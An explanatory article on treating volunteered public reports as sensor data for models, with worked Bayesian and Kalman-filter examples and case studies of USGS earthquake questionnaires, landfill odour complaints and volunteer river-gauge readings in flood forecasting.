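# Humans as sensors: how volunteered observations and local expertise steer AI models and their decisions

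## What it means to use people as sensors

Many AI systems depend on information that members of the public choose to submit. Residents report flooded streets and bad smells, birdwatchers log their sightings, readers flag misleading posts, and chatbot users rate answers. A human sensor is a person whose report serves as a measurement, either of the world or of an AI system's output. Most of these reports are volunteered, rather than collected from a sample of people selected by a researcher. Some senders also have local expertise, which is knowledge of a place or community gained by living or working there.

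The main attraction of using people as sensors is coverage, because instruments are expensive and stand in few places. Around the British landfill studied in *Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions* (Pearce, Smith and colleagues, 2026), 77.4% of residents live in postcode sectors without an air monitor, and for most residents the only record of exposure is their own complaints. People also recognise when something is out of the ordinary. *The Age of Social Sensing* (Wang, Szymanski and colleagues, 2018) lists this ability among their chief advantages over physical sensors. The difficulty is that people's reports don't come with a stated error, as a gauge's readings do.

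### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the idea is *Citizens as sensors*, by the geographer Michael Goodchild (2007). Volunteers were then filling Wikimapia, an open gazetteer, and OpenStreetMap, a free street map, with the kind of information that official agencies had long produced. Goodchild called this information volunteered geographic information and compared three kinds of sensor network. The first consists of fixed instruments. The second consists of instruments that people, vehicles or animals carry, such as the air pollution sensors that researchers gave to children to study asthma. The third consists of people themselves, with their five senses and their ability to interpret what they sense, and he put its size at over 6 billion people.

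Goodchild's most practical example was disasters. After a tsunami or a hurricane, a satellite may take days to pass over the area, and cloud or smoke may hide the ground when it does. People on the ground are already there, know the place and carry phones. Responders in 2007 made very little use of them, partly because they lacked tools to collect and verify what people reported. Goodchild also noted that volunteered information has no citation and no institution to vouch for it. He thought it inevitable that some people would try to undermine such services once others relied on them. Most of the world's population, he added, had no internet access and so could hardly contribute.

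Engineers had a similar idea a year earlier. In *Participatory Sensing*, Burke, Estrin and colleagues (2006) proposed that ordinary phone owners use their handsets' microphones and cameras to gather and share local knowledge. They wanted communities to design their own data-gathering campaigns, with some participants acting as evaluators who verify what others collect. In *Mobile crowdsensing*, Ganti, Ye and Lei (2011) introduced a broader term for people with sensing devices who pool data to measure something of common interest. Guo, Yu and Zhou (2014), in *From Participatory Sensing to Mobile Crowd Sensing*, extended it to include posts and check-ins that people made for social reasons and that analysts later reuse.

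*Crowdsourcing Geospatial Data for Earth and Human Observations*, a review by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), shows that these terms overlap with one another and with citizen science. For judging a report, whether the device or the person does the measuring matters more than which term applies. A phone records street noise differently in a pocket than in the hand, and an engineer can study that error in a laboratory. But a resident may stop complaining after ten unanswered complaints, and testing the phone in a laboratory would not reveal this.

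### Three roles for a human signal

A person's report can update a model's current estimate. In *HARPS (2021)*, for example, a planning framework for a robot that searches for a target with human help, the operator may volunteer a remark about where the target is, or the robot's software may ask for one. The software keeps a probability for every possible location and adjusts these probabilities after each remark, by an amount that depends on how accurate the operator is and how often they respond. When the estimate comes from a running physical model, modellers call this correction data assimilation, and the Kalman filter is one standard method for it.

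A report can also become training data or a reward. *Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which citizens and scientists label industrial smoke emissions to train a model to recognise them. Chatbot developers rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kind of answer that people preferred. According to the survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), the method is based on rankings of competing outputs, and a single verdict on a complete answer doesn't show which part earned it. A mistaken label can affect the trained model's output for as long as the model is in use, whereas a mistaken flood report misleads a live forecast only until better information comes in.

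In the third role, a person checks the model's recommendation and either confirms or stops it. Hsu and colleagues argue that researchers should involve residents in assessing a deployed system and may, under certain conditions, have to stop the system from intervening in the community at all. Finding out whether a check helps requires comparing decisions made with and without the person. Such comparisons are still immature in citizen science. The workshop report *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research (2026)* lists metrics for comparing purely human, purely machine and combined workflows among the field's needs.

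One report can be used in several ways. A complaint about a smell might correct tonight's estimate, join next year's training set and give an inspector a reason to overrule a forecast of clean air. But if the same complaints are used to both train and test a model, the test will overstate how well the model predicts complaints.

### Observation, judgment and preference

"The water is at the bridge" is an observation. It describes the world, so it is true or false whatever the speaker thinks. In *Using Humans as Sensors*, Wang, Amin and colleagues study only claims of this sort, collected from Twitter. The test is to compare the claim with ground truth, the best independent record of what happened. For tweets about which filling stations had fuel after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, that record included credit card purchases of fuel. A river gauge or a dated photograph could serve as the record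 for the bridge.

A neighbour who reports that a household is poor is inferring it from what is visible, perhaps the roof, the children's clothes and whether anyone in the house has work. Psychologists describe such inferences with the lens model, in which a judge infers hidden qualities from visible cues. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* applies the model to people who evaluate chatbot answers, where the links between cues and qualities can be complex. Two honest neighbours may disagree because they weigh the cues differently or mean different things by "poor". Someone has to choose a criterion, such as spending per head, before anyone can test the judgment, and a neighbour who had debt and illness in mind may then fail the test without having made a mistake. Asking neighbours for their reasons helps only to a degree, since research on judgment finds that people have real but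 partial insight into the weights they use.

People often combine an observation and a judgment in one sentence. In the 2018 survey, Wang and colleagues imagine a street fight between police and demonstrators. A government supporter reports that officers are restoring order, while an opponent reports brutality. Both observed a fight, so an analyst who wants to know where it happened can use either report after removing the interpretation.

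"I like this answer" states a preference, which is a fact about the speaker, so no instrument can contradict it. We can still ask whether the person would choose the same way tomorrow, whether other people agree, and whether the preference should guide what a model does for anyone else. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect (2026)* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model that learned from this remark as a correction would start giving everyone vegan pasta recipes. The researchers therefore used a second language model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question. This seems sensible, though the person's feedback then reaches the training data only through another model's judgment.

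*Using Humans as Sensors* excludes opinions and emotions from sensing. By that standard, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is not a measurement. It can become one if the developer first decides what it measures, because satisfaction differs from factual accuracy and a user may be able to report only satisfaction.

### How much one report should count

Bayes' rule states how far a report should move an estimate. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a certain street is flooding. This is the prior, the probability before any report. An observer lives on the street. When the street floods, the observer reports it 80% of the time; this is the reporting rate. When it does not flood, the observer sends a false report 5% of the time, by mistake or on purpose. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the street floods than if it does not:

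likelihood ratio = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 16 = 16/9

After the report, the odds of a flood are 16 to 9, so its probability (the posterior) is 16/25, or 64%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 such situations, 100 floods produce 80 reports and 900 dry occasions produce 45 false ones, so 80 of the 125 reports are true.

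An observer who is right so much more often than wrong still leaves a 36% chance of a dry street, because floods were improbable to begin with. If the model had given 1% instead of 10%, the same report would have raised the chance only to about 14%. Further evidence multiplies the odds again:

| Evidence beyond the model's forecast | Odds | Chance of flooding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 10% |
| One report | 1/9 × 16 | 64% |
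| Two independent reports | 1/9 × 16 × 16 | about 97% |
| One report and a repetition of it | 1/9 × 16 × 1 | 64% |
| Silence from the observer | 1/9 × 0.20/0.95 | about 2% |

Silence counts as evidence here because this observer usually reports floods. Suppose residents of another street report only 8% of floods and send a false report 0.5% of the time when there is no flood. The likelihood ratio of a report is still 16, but silence now lowers the chance of a flood only from 10% to about 9%. Anyone who treats silence from the two streets alike will wrongly conclude that the second is safe. *HARPS* makes the simplifying assumption that its operator is equally likely to respond wherever the target is, so silence carries no information. Volunteers rarely behave this way. In the model that Pearce and colleagues fit to odour reports, the threshold for reporting depends on how sensitive residents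 are, how ready they are to report and how many live in the area.

If an agency instead uses this observer as a check, acting only after the observer confirms a flood, it will miss a fifth of all floods, however much the model improves.

In practice the analyst doesn't know the 80% and the 5% in advance, but *A Survey on Truth Discovery (2015)* collects methods that can estimate such rates for each observer.

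### When a second report adds nothing

The step from 64% to 97% requires the two reports to be independent given the true state of the street. If the street is dry, one observer's error must not make the other's more likely. Gossip breaks this condition. Suppose Bob writes that Main Street is flooded. Wang and colleagues point out that even if his account is genuine, readers can't tell whether he saw the water or heard about it from Sally. If he would pass on Sally's claim just as readily when it is false as when it is true, his message has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a hundred messages like it would leave the estimate at 64%.

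Their system, Apollo, accounts for this in its calculations. It uses follower links and retweets to work out who might be repeating whom, and it estimates how often each follower repeats an earlier source. The probability of such a repeat is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels out when Apollo compares the two possibilities. In the Hurricane Sandy test, on 12,931 tweets, over 90% of the tweets that Apollo ranked highest were true, against less than half in the raw collection. When it combined follower and retweet links, Apollo did nearly 20% better than an earlier algorithm that assumed independent sources. Discarding dependent sources did slightly worse than keeping them all, because it also removed useful information.

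The result is encouraging for observations that somebody can check later. The graders looked only at the top 150 claims from each method and counted every unconfirmed claim as false, so the measured precision is, if anything, too low. It is much less certain how many real events the system missed, because that check covered only five news events. Apollo found all five, and the earlier algorithm missed two. The researchers left deliberate collusion to future work.

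Conflicting reports raise a separate problem. If one report has a ratio of 16 and another denies it with a ratio of 1/16, the odds return to 1/9, as if nobody had reported anything. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment (2021)* notes that many people find this unsatisfying, and that probability theory has no settled remedy. For dependent reports, it recommends tracking where each report came from and warns against expecting complicated mathematics to correct for an echo chamber.

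Reports can also depend on each other even when the observers have had no contact. Two neighbours who look at the same dark road in heavy rain may both mistake a deep puddle for a flood. Reports can depend on the model too. An observer who has just read a flood warning based on the model's forecast may be quicker to see a flood, and multiplying the forecast by that observer's report then counts part of the forecast twice.

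### Four sources of error

Observers make mistakes, such as misreading a water level or, as Hsu and colleagues warn of community data, looking for evidence of what they already believe. Reporting rates are unequal, so a map of reports partly shows where volunteers are active. Huang and colleagues give the example of bird records, which are concentrated on common species in accessible areas during migration. Reports also depend on one another, and *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing (2014)* adds that people often share only a rating or a vote, influenced by the ratings they have seen, and not the underlying observation. Manipulation deliberately combines several of these problems, because a group, or one person with many accounts, can send false reports that agree with each other and look independent.

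## Calibrating public reports of earthquakes and landfill odour

Volunteered reports come without a stated error, but calibration can supply one. An analyst collects reports from places that already have instruments, fits the relation between the reports and the measurements, and can then convert later reports to the instrument's scale. Seismologists have done this for more than twenty years. A recent study at a British landfill has tried the same with complaints about smell, which are harder to calibrate.

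### From a questionnaire to an earthquake intensity

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs a website called "Did You Feel It?", where anyone can describe an earthquake they have just experienced. It had collected over five million responses by 2019 (Quitoriano and Wald, 2020, *USGS "Did You Feel It?"*). The website measures intensity, the strength of shaking at one place, on a scale from I (not felt) to X (extreme). Magnitude describes the earthquake as a whole. The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California had a single magnitude of 6.7, but its intensity ranged from IX near the epicentre to V about 60 to 200 miles away.

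Few people could name the intensity they felt, so the questionnaire asks what happened around them. Eight of its questions count towards the result. The software groups responses by area, either a ZIP code or a square 1 or 10 km across. For each question it averages the answers from that area, multiplies the average by a fixed weight and adds up the eight products. The averages in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic:

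| Question | Range | Weight | Average answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you feel it? | 0–1 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| How strong was the shaking? | 0–5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| How did you react? | 0–5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Was it difficult to stand or walk? | 0–1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Did objects rattle or fall off shelves? | 0–1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Did pictures move or end up askew? | 0–1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
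| Did furniture slide or topple? | 0–1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Was there damage to the building? | 0–3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 13.8 |

A formula then converts the sum into an intensity:

intensity = 3.40 × ln(13.8) − 4.38 = 4.5

The two constants come from a calibration against expert judgment. In the 1990s the seismologists Lori Dengler and James Dewey collected answers by telephone, calculated a weighted sum for each community, and fitted these sums to the intensities that experts had assigned by traditional methods. The USGS later extended the fit with more data and moved the questionnaire online.

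Averaging by question rather than by person lets people report whatever they could observe, since somebody in a room without pictures can't say whether pictures moved. It also gives some individuals a lot of influence. Suppose nobody in the invented town had answered the question about pictures, and one more resident now answers yes. That one answer increases the sum from 13.0 to 15.0 and the whole town's intensity by half a unit.

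### Checking the public against seismometers

An intensity value is useful only if different respondents would have produced much the same value. *USGS "Did You Feel It?" Internet-based macroseismic intensity maps* (Wald, Quitoriano and colleagues, 2011) describes a test of this on the large Californian record. Analysts repeatedly resampled the responses from within 2 km of a ground-motion measurement and recalculated the intensity. The standard deviation was about 0.25 units with ten responses and fell below 0.10 with more. One unit corresponds to roughly a doubling of peak ground motion, so 0.25 units is a difference of about 20%.

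Resampling the same people tests repeatability. If everyone in a town overstates the shaking in the same way, only an independent measurement will reveal it. The USGS also publishes ShakeMap, which starts from seismometer readings and generally agrees with the map of public reports where both have plenty of data. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the USGS uses the public's reports to fit the equations that convert ground motion into intensity. The agreement about which places shook harder than others is better evidence that the reports are accurate, since a conversion equation could hardly produce it by itself.

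Where seismometers are sparse, ShakeMap uses intensities from public reports and weights them by their uncertainty, which depends on how many people responded. Atkinson and Wald (2007), in *"Did You Feel It?" Intensity Data*, used these reports to show that earthquakes in the central and eastern United States shake a wider area more strongly than Californian earthquakes of the same magnitude.

The method works best in the middle of the scale. People who felt nothing rarely visit the website, and Quitoriano and Wald report that they send fewer than 3% of responses, although their answers are needed to find the edge of the felt area. From intensity VIII upwards, the scale mainly describes structural damage, which takes an engineer to grade, and residents may have no power or internet connection. The respondent's building and situation can shift a report by around 0.6 units. The questionnaire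 asks about both, but the USGS doesn't correct for them and relies on a large number of responses to average out their effects.

Protection against false reports is fairly light. The software discards any area whose intensity differs by more than three units from the value expected for the earthquake's magnitude and distance, roughly an eightfold difference in ground motion. Staff sometimes remove obvious outliers by hand after large events, and ShakeMap keeps a version calculated without public reports. Quitoriano and Wald know of few spurious entries during significant earthquakes, but a false entry close to the expected value would pass the filter.

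Odour reports are harder to calibrate than earthquake reports. Shaking lasts seconds or minutes, reaches everybody in the area at about the same time, and is recorded by a network of instruments. A landfill can emit gas day and night for years, but residents choose when to complain and there are few monitors nearby.

### Odour reports around a British landfill

The landfill gives off hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs at concentrations far below those that are toxic. The World Health Organization (WHO) guideline for avoiding substantial odour complaints is 7 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), averaged over 30 minutes. Regulators don't normally require landfills to monitor the gas. This site has monitors because its emissions had caused an emergency in the surrounding community, as Pearce, Smith and colleagues explain in *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill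 Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026).

That paper, from August 2026, describes a model that uses weather measurements to estimate whether the gas exceeds guideline levels. The researchers trained it on the monitors' readings and compared its alerts with residents' reports. The average concentration the researchers calculated for the main monitor in 2024 fell to 1.3 µg/m³ in the early afternoon and peaked at 9.7 µg/m³ around two in the morning, when cold, still air traps gas near the ground and many potential reporters are asleep.

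In November 2026 the same group reversed the approach with a new system, SENTINEL, which uses residents' reports and the public weather forecast as inputs. Pearce and colleagues excluded all readings from instruments at the site so that they could use the gas monitors as ground truth.

The reports came from the local council, which records when the resident noticed the smell, the postcode, and a rating of the smell's strength from 0 to 6. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 9,078 reports from March 2023 to January 2026, from ten postcode sectors with 82,288 residents. In the main period of analysis, January 2024 to March 2025, nearly two thirds of the reports came from the two sectors next to the landfill, C and G, which are also the only ones with monitors. The study doesn't include contacts made to the Environment Agency, the national regulator, which received between 2.8 and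 4.9 times as many as the council each year. Leaving them out probably has little effect on timing, because the weekly counts from the two organisations rise and fall together almost exactly.

The researchers also had to correct their ground truth, the hydrogen sulphide readings, because the monitors had read too low from their installation until August 2023. They used corrections that the regulator published afterwards.

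### How SENTINEL turns reports into exposure

The wind can carry the same emission over a neighbourhood one night and away from it the next. SENTINEL therefore starts by feeding the Met Office forecast into a dispersion model, which follows puffs of gas as the air moves and dilutes them. The simulated landfill always emits one gram per second, so the output is the concentration each sector would receive per unit of gas emitted. It does not depend on how much gas the real landfill gives off.

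People enter through the psychometric reporting model. Psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on a physical stimulus, commonly describes detection with an S-shaped curve, and the researchers use such a curve for reporting:

P(report) = q × F((log₁₀ c − log₁₀ α) / σ)

Here c is the concentration of hydrogen sulphide and F is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The threshold α is the concentration at which the probability of a report reaches half of its upper limit q. The spread σ describes how gradually the probability rises, and reflects how much residents differ in sensitivity and readiness to report. With a spread of 0.55, a value from published research, the probability is 84% of its maximum at about 3.5 times the threshold and 16% at about 1/3.5 of the threshold.

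In this formula, a "report" means at least one report from a sector in a six-hour window. One complaint counts the same as forty, so a resident can't inflate the estimate by complaining repeatedly within a window. However, the threshold then describes a whole sector rather than a typical resident, so it depends partly on population. If every resident independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting in a given window, the 9,059 residents of sector C would produce at least one report about 60% of the time, while the 5,042 residents of sector F, breathing the same air, would do so about 40% of the time.

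To find the threshold, the researchers fitted the curve to sector C's reports and the nearest monitor. The probability of a report reached half its limit when the highest 30-minute concentration in the window was 11.5 µg/m³ (interval 5.7 to 15.6). This is between one and a half and two times the WHO guideline, though the interval includes the guideline.

The exposure estimate runs the relation backwards and leaves the monitors out. The unknown is now the strength of the source, whose logarithm is x:

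P(sector reports) = g + (q − g) × F((x + log₁₀ C − μ) / σ)

C is the concentration that the dispersion model gives for a nominal emission, g is the background rate of reports unrelated to the gas, and μ is the midpoint of the curve. The software considers 241 possible values of x. After each six-hour window, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every value, based on which sectors had reports and which did not. If the modelled plume lay over a sector all night and nobody there complained, high values of x become less probable. The source strength in one window also depends on its value in the previous window, so a single unusual night can't change the estimate much.

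Reports alone can't determine absolute concentrations, because adding the same amount to x and to μ leaves every probability unchanged. A strong source near tolerant residents therefore produces the same reports as a weak source near sensitive ones. The researchers assume that a window at the midpoint of the curve has a peak concentration equal to the WHO guideline, 7 µg/m³. With the published spread, a window one spread higher has a peak of about 25 µg/m³, and a window one spread lower has about 2. They use the dispersion model's ratio between the peak and the six-hour average to convert each peak to an average, then add up the windows to get a sector's exposure for the month.

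### How closely the reports followed the gas

The main result is a correlation of 0.92 between the monthly share of six-hour periods with at least three reports and the monthly share in which hydrogen sulphide at the main monitor exceeded 7 µg/m³. The researchers tried 84 definitions of an odour episode and acknowledge that this one gave the highest correlation; the median was 0.52. The best of 84 results will usually overstate how well a method works, so the 0.85 from the definition they fixed before the analysis is a fairer estimate. Both correlations are based on only 15 months of data. The large drop in early 2025 doesn't explain the match, since the higher correlation is still 0.91 without the months from January 2025 onwards.

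Weather is a more serious worry, because a still, cold night raises the gas concentration and may also change how people behave. Reports and gas levels could therefore rise and fall together even if the gas prompted none of the reports. To test this, the researchers compared daily reports with daily gas levels after allowing for weather, season, day of the week and recent reporting. The remaining correlation was 0.41, much lower than the monthly figure but clearly above zero. Reports showed no comparable relation with sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides or particles. A source position calculated from the reports alone was 141 metres from the landfill.

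Whether people reported a smell was more informative than how strong they rated it. Their ratings, from 0 to 6, had a correlation of only 0.28 with gas levels. "Did You Feel It?" gets more information from its respondents' descriptions, perhaps because it asks about objects and furniture as well as impressions, and averages each answer over many people.

Neighbours might also prompt each other to complain, in which case their reports would not be independent. If prompting caused most bursts of reports, removing the bursts should have improved the match between the reports and the gas. Removing them never improved it, and in 56 of 72 versions of the test it weakened the match more than removing the same number of reports at random. Bursts therefore seem to occur largely because the plume has arrived. The test can't rule out some prompting among people who are all inside the plume. The exposure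 estimate partly avoids this problem by ignoring the number of reports in a window.

The estimated amount of gas is much less certain than its timing. Over 14 months, the estimated exposure was 0.64 to 0.87 times the measured exposure in sector C and 1.41 to 1.87 times in sector G. Other reasonable ways of converting between averaging times widen the range to between 0.38 and 2.40, which is the basis for the paper's phrase "within a factor of three". Weekly estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and the estimate for the worst month in sector G was 4.9 times too high.

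These figures also come from a test that wasn't blind. The calculation used no gas data, but the researchers chose the WHO guideline and the published spread after comparing alternatives with the monitor readings. When they used human detection thresholds instead, the estimates fell to 0.18 and 0.41 times the measured level. Someone applying the method at a landfill without monitors couldn't tell which choice was right.

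Comparisons between places are weaker still. The dispersion model ranked sectors C and G in the wrong order, and distance from the landfill alone ranked the ten sectors about as well as the reports did. Reports per head did not vary clearly with deprivation or age, though only a strong trend would be detectable with ten sectors. The sound use of the reports is to compare different months in the same sector. Nobody has checked the estimated exposure in the eight sectors without a monitor, where the method would be most useful.

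### Forecasting the next complaints

SENTINEL also forecasts how many reports the council will receive. This forecast uses the actual counts, and a Kalman filter corrects the estimated level of reporting as new reports arrive. SENTINEL then adjusts that estimate for the days ahead using the forecast weather and the dispersion model.

The researchers measured skill on a scale where 0 is no better than the average count for that weekday and month, and 1 is a perfect forecast. With the data delays that a working service would face, SENTINEL's skill was 0.64 one day ahead and 0.50 four days ahead. But reporting changes slowly, so repeating the last recorded count, a method called persistence, also works well. One day ahead, SENTINEL's advantage over persistence was 0.145, with an interval from −0.038 to 0.214. Because the interval includes zero, SENTINEL may have no advantage at that range.

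The evidence for SENTINEL is stronger for forecasts four days ahead, where it beat plain persistence by 0.32 and damped persistence by 0.21 (interval 0.10 to 0.30). Damped persistence starts from the usual count and adds only part of the latest departure from it. These comparisons leave out the data delays. In the researchers' simulations, none of their methods produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should, so the intervals are also somewhat too narrow.

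The weather forecast adds information that past reports lack. After allowing for the report history, the one-day forecast still had a correlation of 0.50 with the next day's reports. But an ordinary regression with the same weather and dispersion inputs did equally well (0.53), so the gain comes from the inputs, and SENTINEL's particular design seems to matter little.

SENTINEL's forecast is not yet much use for warning people about gas, and even an accurate forecast of complaints may predict gas levels poorly. The researchers compared 166 alerts from SENTINEL with 166 from persistence, all warning of high gas two to four days ahead. SENTINEL gave 136 false alerts and persistence gave 158, but this advantage was not consistent when the researchers trained the model differently or left out part of the record.

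### The capping of the landfill in 2025

Between 6 January and 21 February 2025 the operator covered the last open areas of the landfill. This gave the researchers a test that ordinary weather could not, because the source changed while the monitors and the reporting channel stayed in place. They compared February to April 2025 with the same months of 2024:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Odour reports | fell fourteenfold (interval 6 to 32) |
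| Half-hours with hydrogen sulphide above 7 µg/m³ | fell sixfold |
| Peak hydrogen sulphide over 30 minutes | fell to 4% of its earlier level |
| Peak methane over 30 minutes | no detectable change |
| Gas transport in the dispersion model | no detectable change |

The last two rows rule out the simplest alternative explanations. The wind hadn't become more favourable to residents, and landfill gas was still reaching the monitors, which continued to detect methane from the same waste. The smelly part of the gas had fallen. The methane figure is too imprecise to exclude a fall of up to about half, and the records don't separate the effect of the cap from that of gas extraction and flaring. This is still the best evidence in the study that the reports respond to the source itself.

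Reports fell fourteenfold, while time above the guideline fell sixfold and peak gas levels fell about twenty-fivefold, so whether residents seem to have become less willing to complain depends on the measure of gas. Dividing reports by measured exposure gives a more direct comparison. In sector C, reports per unit of gas fell to 0.69 of their earlier level, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.12, which includes no change. In sector G they fell to 0.14, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.65, a larger drop than at any other point in the record. Reporting habits therefore probably changed in sector G but may not have changed in sector C. The study doesn't establish why, but residents may complain less about an occasional smell than about one that has kept them awake for weeks.

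Such a change is drift, as when an instrument's readings slowly move away from the true value. There are signs of drift before the capping too, because the Environment Agency's share of all reports varied considerably more than chance would produce. People's readiness to report, or at least their choice of whom to tell, was already changing.

Drift is the reason that reports can date a change but can't measure its size. Suppose for simplicity that

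reports = readiness × exposure

A fourteenfold fall in reports could mean that exposure fell fourteenfold and readiness to report stayed the same, or that exposure fell sixfold and readiness dropped to 43% of its earlier level. The council's log would look the same in both cases. Because the curve is S-shaped, the effect of a given fall in gas also depends on where it starts. A fall from 3.5 times the threshold to the threshold removes about two fifths of the windows with a report, and a second fall of the same proportion removes about two thirds of those that remain.

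Despite these problems, reports can still show when the odour changed, as long as people's readiness to report changes gradually. The council received 1,620 reports in January 2025, 79 in February and no more than 24 a month from April. A statistical search for a single step in the reports dated it to 7 February, with an interval from 22 January to 18 February. The same search on the gas readings gave 17 January, with an interval from mid-November to mid-March, so the order of the two steps remains unknown. A sudden change in reporting could have another cause, such as the closure of a complaints line, but here the monitors confirmed that the gas had changed as well.

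Uncorrected drift lowered SENTINEL's exposure estimates, because its conversion assumes a fixed threshold. After the capping, the ratio of estimated to measured exposure fell to about 0.4 of its earlier value in both sectors. At the one monitor in sector G that stayed the same throughout, the discrepancy was smaller and could be due to chance. The forecast of report counts did not have this problem, because it adjusts to a fall in recent reports whatever the cause.

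A monitor in another sector isn't a reliable substitute for one in the sector itself. The researchers tried correcting each sector's estimate with the change measured in the other. Although the two monitors stand less than 800 metres apart, the corrected estimate was 0.79 times the true change in sector G and 1.89 times in sector C. They conclude that estimating the size of a change requires a monitor in the sector concerned, and that the conversion from reports to gas levels needs recalibrating against a monitor from time to time.

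Seismologists can recalibrate more easily, since each well-recorded earthquake adds new pairs of reports and readings. At this landfill, reports almost stopped after April 2025, leaving very little data for estimating a new threshold. The method has also not yet been tested at a second site, and the public at this one was unusually vocal. An older council log holds 19,014 reports from 2021 alone. The researchers kept it separate because it recorded when people filed a report rather than when they noticed the smell.

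## Volunteer river readings and news reports in flood models

The forecast of complaints at the landfill used a Kalman filter to correct a running estimate. Flood forecasters apply the same filter to river models, and can correct them with water levels that volunteers read from gauges. People also contribute less directly through news reports of past floods, which developers can use to train flood models.

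### How the filter weighs a reading

Suppose a river model gives a water level of 2.0 m at a bridge, and a volunteer reads 2.6 m from the staff gauge, a marked board that stands in the water. The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

new estimate = model + K × (reading − model)

The weight K is the Kalman gain. At 0 the filter ignores the reading, and at 1 the reading replaces the model's estimate.

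The best value of K depends on how large the two errors usually are. Let P be the variance of the model's error and R the variance of the observer's, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If both errors average zero and are independent of each other, the error variance of the new estimate is

(1 − K)² × P + K² × R

To find the smallest variance, set the derivative with respect to K to zero:

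−2(1 − K) × P + 2K × R = 0, so K = P / (P + R)

The remaining variance is (1 − K) × P, which is always less than P. If both errors are normally distributed, this update follows from the same Bayes' rule used earlier for the chance of a flooded street, applied here to a quantity instead of a yes-or-no event.

Suppose the model's standard deviation is 0.3 m, so P = 0.09. An observer with a standard deviation of 0.6 m has R = 0.36, so the gain is K = 0.09/0.45 = 0.2. The estimate moves a fifth of the way to the reading, to 2.12 m. For a more careful observer, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the gain is 0.09/0.13 = 0.69 and the estimate moves to about 2.42 m.

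The filter uses whatever R the modeller enters, and the modeller may be wrong about the observer:

| Observer's actual error | Error the modeller assumes | Gain | New estimate | Actual error of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.20 | 2.12 m | 0.27 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.69 | 2.42 m | 0.17 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m | 0.69 | 2.42 m | 0.43 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.6 m | 0.20 | 2.12 m | 0.24 m |

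In the third row, the modeller trusts a careless observer too much, and the resulting error is larger than the model's 0.3 m error alone. Trusting a careful observer too little still improves the estimate somewhat. In this example, at least, a modeller who knows nothing about the observer does better to assume that the reading has a large error.

More readings can compensate for careless ones. The average of nine readings with independent errors of 0.6 m has an error of 0.2 m, about the same as one reading from a careful observer. Averaging does not remove an error that all nine readings share, such as one caused by a gauge that has slipped in the mud.

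The benefit of a reading also fades, because new errors in rainfall and river flow add to P as the model runs. Suppose they add 0.02 each hour. The careful observer's reading reduces P from 0.09 to 0.028, but after three hours without another reading, P has risen to 0.088.

### Simulated volunteers on four rivers

Mazzoleni, Verlaan and colleagues (2017), in *Can assimilation of crowdsourced data in hydrological modelling improve flood prediction?*, tested this approach on twelve floods, three in each of four catchments. The catchments were the Brue in Somerset, the Sieve in Tuscany, the Alzette in Luxembourg and the upper Bacchiglione, upstream of Vicenza in north-eastern Italy. A European project, WeSenseIt, had installed three staff gauges in the Bacchiglione catchment whose readings people could send in by phone. But the researchers had no volunteer readings from any of the floods, so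 they generated synthetic ones.

For the first three rivers, they interpolated the official hourly flow record at the catchment's outlet to get values at other moments. For the Bacchiglione, they ran the local water authority's flood model with the actual rainfall and treated the resulting flows as what volunteers would have seen.

The filter in these models works with flow, in cubic metres per second, but volunteers read the water level. Hydrologists convert level to flow with a rating curve fitted to each site, which adds error. The researchers assumed that the error in an official sensor's flow value has a standard deviation of 10% of the flow. For each volunteer reading, they drew this percentage at random between 10% and 30%, so a volunteer's error variance could be up to nine times the sensor's.

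The model calculates the flow once an hour, so readings that arrive between calculations need an extra step. For a reading at 10:20, the researchers' method estimates the model's state at that time by going a third of the way from its 10:00 value to its 11:00 value. It applies the Kalman update to that estimate, then carries the corrected state forward to 11:00. If another reading arrives at 10:45, the method repeats the procedure.

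The researchers tested eleven scenarios in which the readings went progressively from regular and accurate to random in both timing and accuracy, with between 1 and 100 readings an hour. The last scenario also included whole hours without readings. They repeated each random scenario 100 times and scored the forecasts by their Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than the average observed value.

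The accuracy of the readings mattered more than when they arrived. Forecasts were better when readings arrived at random times with a small fixed error than when they arrived on schedule with varying errors. About ten readings an hour gave most of the available improvement. For three flood peaks on the Brue that were examined more closely, the readings improved the predicted height more than the predicted timing, which improved by only about an hour.

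Timing mattered when there were long gaps between readings. Scores fell sharply in the scenario with empty hours, even with plentiful readings at other times. On the Bacchiglione, volunteers at the same place as an official sensor needed to send 10 to 20 readings an hour to match it for forecasts four hours ahead. When there were gaps in their readings, even more than 50 an hour weren't enough.

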